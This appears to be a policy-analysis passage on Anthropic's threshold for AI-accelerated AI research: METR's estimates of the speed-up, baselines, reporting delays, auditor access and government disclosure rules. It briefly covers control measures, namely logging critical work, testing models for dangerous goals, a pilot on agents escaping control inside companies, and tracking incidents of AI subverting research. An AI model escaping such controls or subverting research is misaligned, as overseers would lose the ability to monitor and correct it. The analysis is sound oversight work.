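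A company could meet all three conditions with R below one. Suppose strong feedback begins suddenly in Anthropic's example, outside inputs keep growing as before, and $\beta$ is 0.4 as in earlier sections. In the Jones model, a laboratory with an R of 1.2 would reach the doubling after about 1.8 years. With an R of 0.9, it would reach the doubling after about 3.1 years and would still be speeding up, but its progress would slow if it stopped adding staff and chips. Crossing the threshold therefore would not prove that research had become self-sustaining, but it is still a reasonable trigger because very fast progress is risky even when it depends on outside inputs.

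Anthropic has revised the definition twice since rewriting the policy in February. It described the April revision as a clarification. In July, it excluded a harder case, in which AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace level. This exclusion fits the mathematics, because a level pace while outside inputs are growing implies an R below one. Anthropic also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

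### From "not yet" to "imminently"

Anthropic applies the threshold in risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In the February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, and recommended more early-warning indicators.

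Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gave more attention to acceleration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic believed that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was a factor of just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative for the public than "less than two".

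The August statement also differs slightly from the policy because it only compares research with and without AI, while the policy requires a comparison with the past as well. If the pace of progress would have halved without AI, and AI restored it to its old level, AI would have doubled the pace without bringing the company any closer to the threshold.

On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra reports that in the same week Anthropic said, in the filing for its planned stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

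Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. Her case that AI is the cause is strong, because the policy requires only that AI's role be plausible, and METR thinks AI explains most of the acceleration. Her case about the rate is weaker, because METR's main estimate of 1.9 is just below two. Anthropic can also count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed, so whether someone says "imminently" or "already" may depend mainly on how confident they are about the next few months.

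### What crossing the threshold would change

Crossing the threshold would not automatically stop development. Semafor reports that before February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. It replaced this promise with more flexible responses, partly because competitors might continue anyway. Under the current policy, Anthropic would delay development if it was clearly ahead of every competitor and could not yet make a strong argument that it had contained the risk. It would also delay if all its close competitors had strong safety measures and it had not yet matched them.

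In other circumstances, Anthropic plans to respond with better security and closer monitoring. It would keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, test its models systematically for dangerous goals, and finish a set of ambitious security research projects that it had launched by April. It recommends much more for the whole industry, including protection against model theft by the best-resourced states and against misuse by insiders, up to and including a company's chief executive, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

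The clearest new obligation would be outside review, which Anthropic must commission when a risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request a review at any time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report, and argues that it should next time.

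OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its highest level for self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A laboratory that had doubled its pace could therefore be at Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's highest level. OpenAI's next level down is AI that helps every researcher as much as a highly capable mid-career engineer would as an assistant.

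Google DeepMind's 2025 framework separates acceleration, where AI has substantially sped up progress compared with historical rates, from automation, where AI can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost. According to the forecasting service FutureSearch, Google DeepMind listed both levels as not reached for its Gemini 4 Argon model. FutureSearch put the chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing either level by late 2027 at about 30 per cent. Because companies define their thresholds differently, it is hard to compare them by whether they have crossed their own.

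### Baselines and blind spots

Because the ratio is so close to two, the choice of baseline can decide the result. Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, which is more than double the company's best earlier stretch if that stretch ran at 14 points a year, but not if it ran at 16. Anthropic chooses which models belong to the stretch and judges when help from AI became "significant". A later date could bring faster, partly AI-assisted progress into the baseline and make a doubling harder to reach. Publishing the baseline and the models used to calculate it in advance would remove most of this freedom.

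Anthropic can also change the threshold, as it did a week before the August report's cut-off date. Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects companies to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act early if a model seems dangerous without crossing it. He argues that companies should honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, because the purpose of setting one in advance is to stop them rationalising later.

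A threshold based on overall capability can miss a model that is unusually good at research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says the August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic does not plan to release. Mowshowitz reports that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, which he estimates is about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Such a model could strengthen the loop considerably while barely raising the index. The policy's other criterion, the replacement of all researchers, would be met only at full automation.

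### Slow reports and fast progress

The outside review of the August report appeared 16 weeks after the 15 July cut-off. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's index rises nine points in that time, about as much as it would from two doublings of training compute. The delay can be longer for a model that staff begin using just after a cut-off date, which might not appear in a risk report for seven months. But if Anthropic decides that the model poses significantly greater risks, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision.

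Responses also take time to prepare, so a warning has to come well before the threshold. If a laboratory needs a year to build adequate security, then in the earlier example with an R of 1.2, it would have to start when overall progress was only 1.3 times its old pace. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so nobody could reliably detect a change that small from a capability index. The early trigger would have to use leading indicators, such as trials of new models or the share of spending on research inference compute. Anthropic acknowledges that it might be sensible to set earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses.

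How certain a company should be before it acts depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. METR's central estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A company that acts only when the central estimate or the whole interval is above two would do nothing yet, while one that acts when the upper end passes two would already have responded. Using the upper end is sensible for measures such as informing a government or commissioning a review, where a false alarm does little harm. It is reasonable to require stronger evidence for a pause in development, where a false alarm would do far more.

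### Outside auditors

An auditor can examine trade secrets without publishing them, but companies have so far set the terms of access and publication. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay, using 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and some tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different part of the August risk report for METR, Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing.

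METR had much more access in the later acceleration study, though Anthropic also redacted much more. METR secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This protects readers from mistaking a partial account for a complete one, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

Anthropic's rules for a mandatory review are better in several respects. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company, sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and comments publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. But the reviewer may not disclose confidential details such as a model's size or cost, which outsiders would need to calculate algorithmic efficiency. As a compromise, the reviewer could publish its own estimate of R, with a range and a list of the inputs it checked.

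An auditor with access to several companies could also study the gains that pass between them. These gains matter because laboratories might together sustain acceleration that none could sustain alone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that such access is possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which examined the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies but did not measure acceleration.

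### Governments, public totals and the law

Confidential reporting would let a government compare companies without revealing their methods to competitors. Chan and colleagues consider four metrics promising for this: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents of AI subverting research, the distribution of compute, and the capital share. Publishing the incidents could embarrass a company, and publishing its distribution of compute could help its rivals.

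Toner and colleagues note that the US government could collect such data through its existing voluntary partnerships with companies, or compel disclosure under laws such as the Defense Production Act. But some of their workshop participants with government experience valued the information companies already shared informally, and legal requirements might lead company lawyers to restrict it. A fixed list of indicators could also become outdated. For example, a rule based on the share of code that AI writes would already be of little use.

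Industry-wide totals are safer to publish but can hide the company that matters most. Suppose five equally large companies each spend 10 per cent of their research budget on running AI researchers, and one raises its share to 50 per cent. The average rises only to 18 per cent, as it would if all five had raised their shares modestly. A government that received each company's figures could tell these cases apart, so public totals work best as a supplement to confidential reports.

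Employees are another check, because they can notice when public statements differ from internal ones. In July Anthropic stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive fully unredacted risk reports. At least 200 people must still receive them, and the rest get a lightly redacted version. Toner and colleagues point out that most whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct, and accelerating research is not illegal. They cite California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) as a law with protections designed for AI employees.

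SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are confidential, but they need not include a company's research inference compute, its efficiency growth or the uplift from its latest model. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues judged that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI did much to reveal indicators of research automation. They added that the EU's AI Act might not apply to models that companies use only internally and outside the EU.

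In Britain, AISI is working with companies to develop technical practices that could later inform formal standards. AISI states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. METR's access to Anthropic likewise depended on an agreement with the company.
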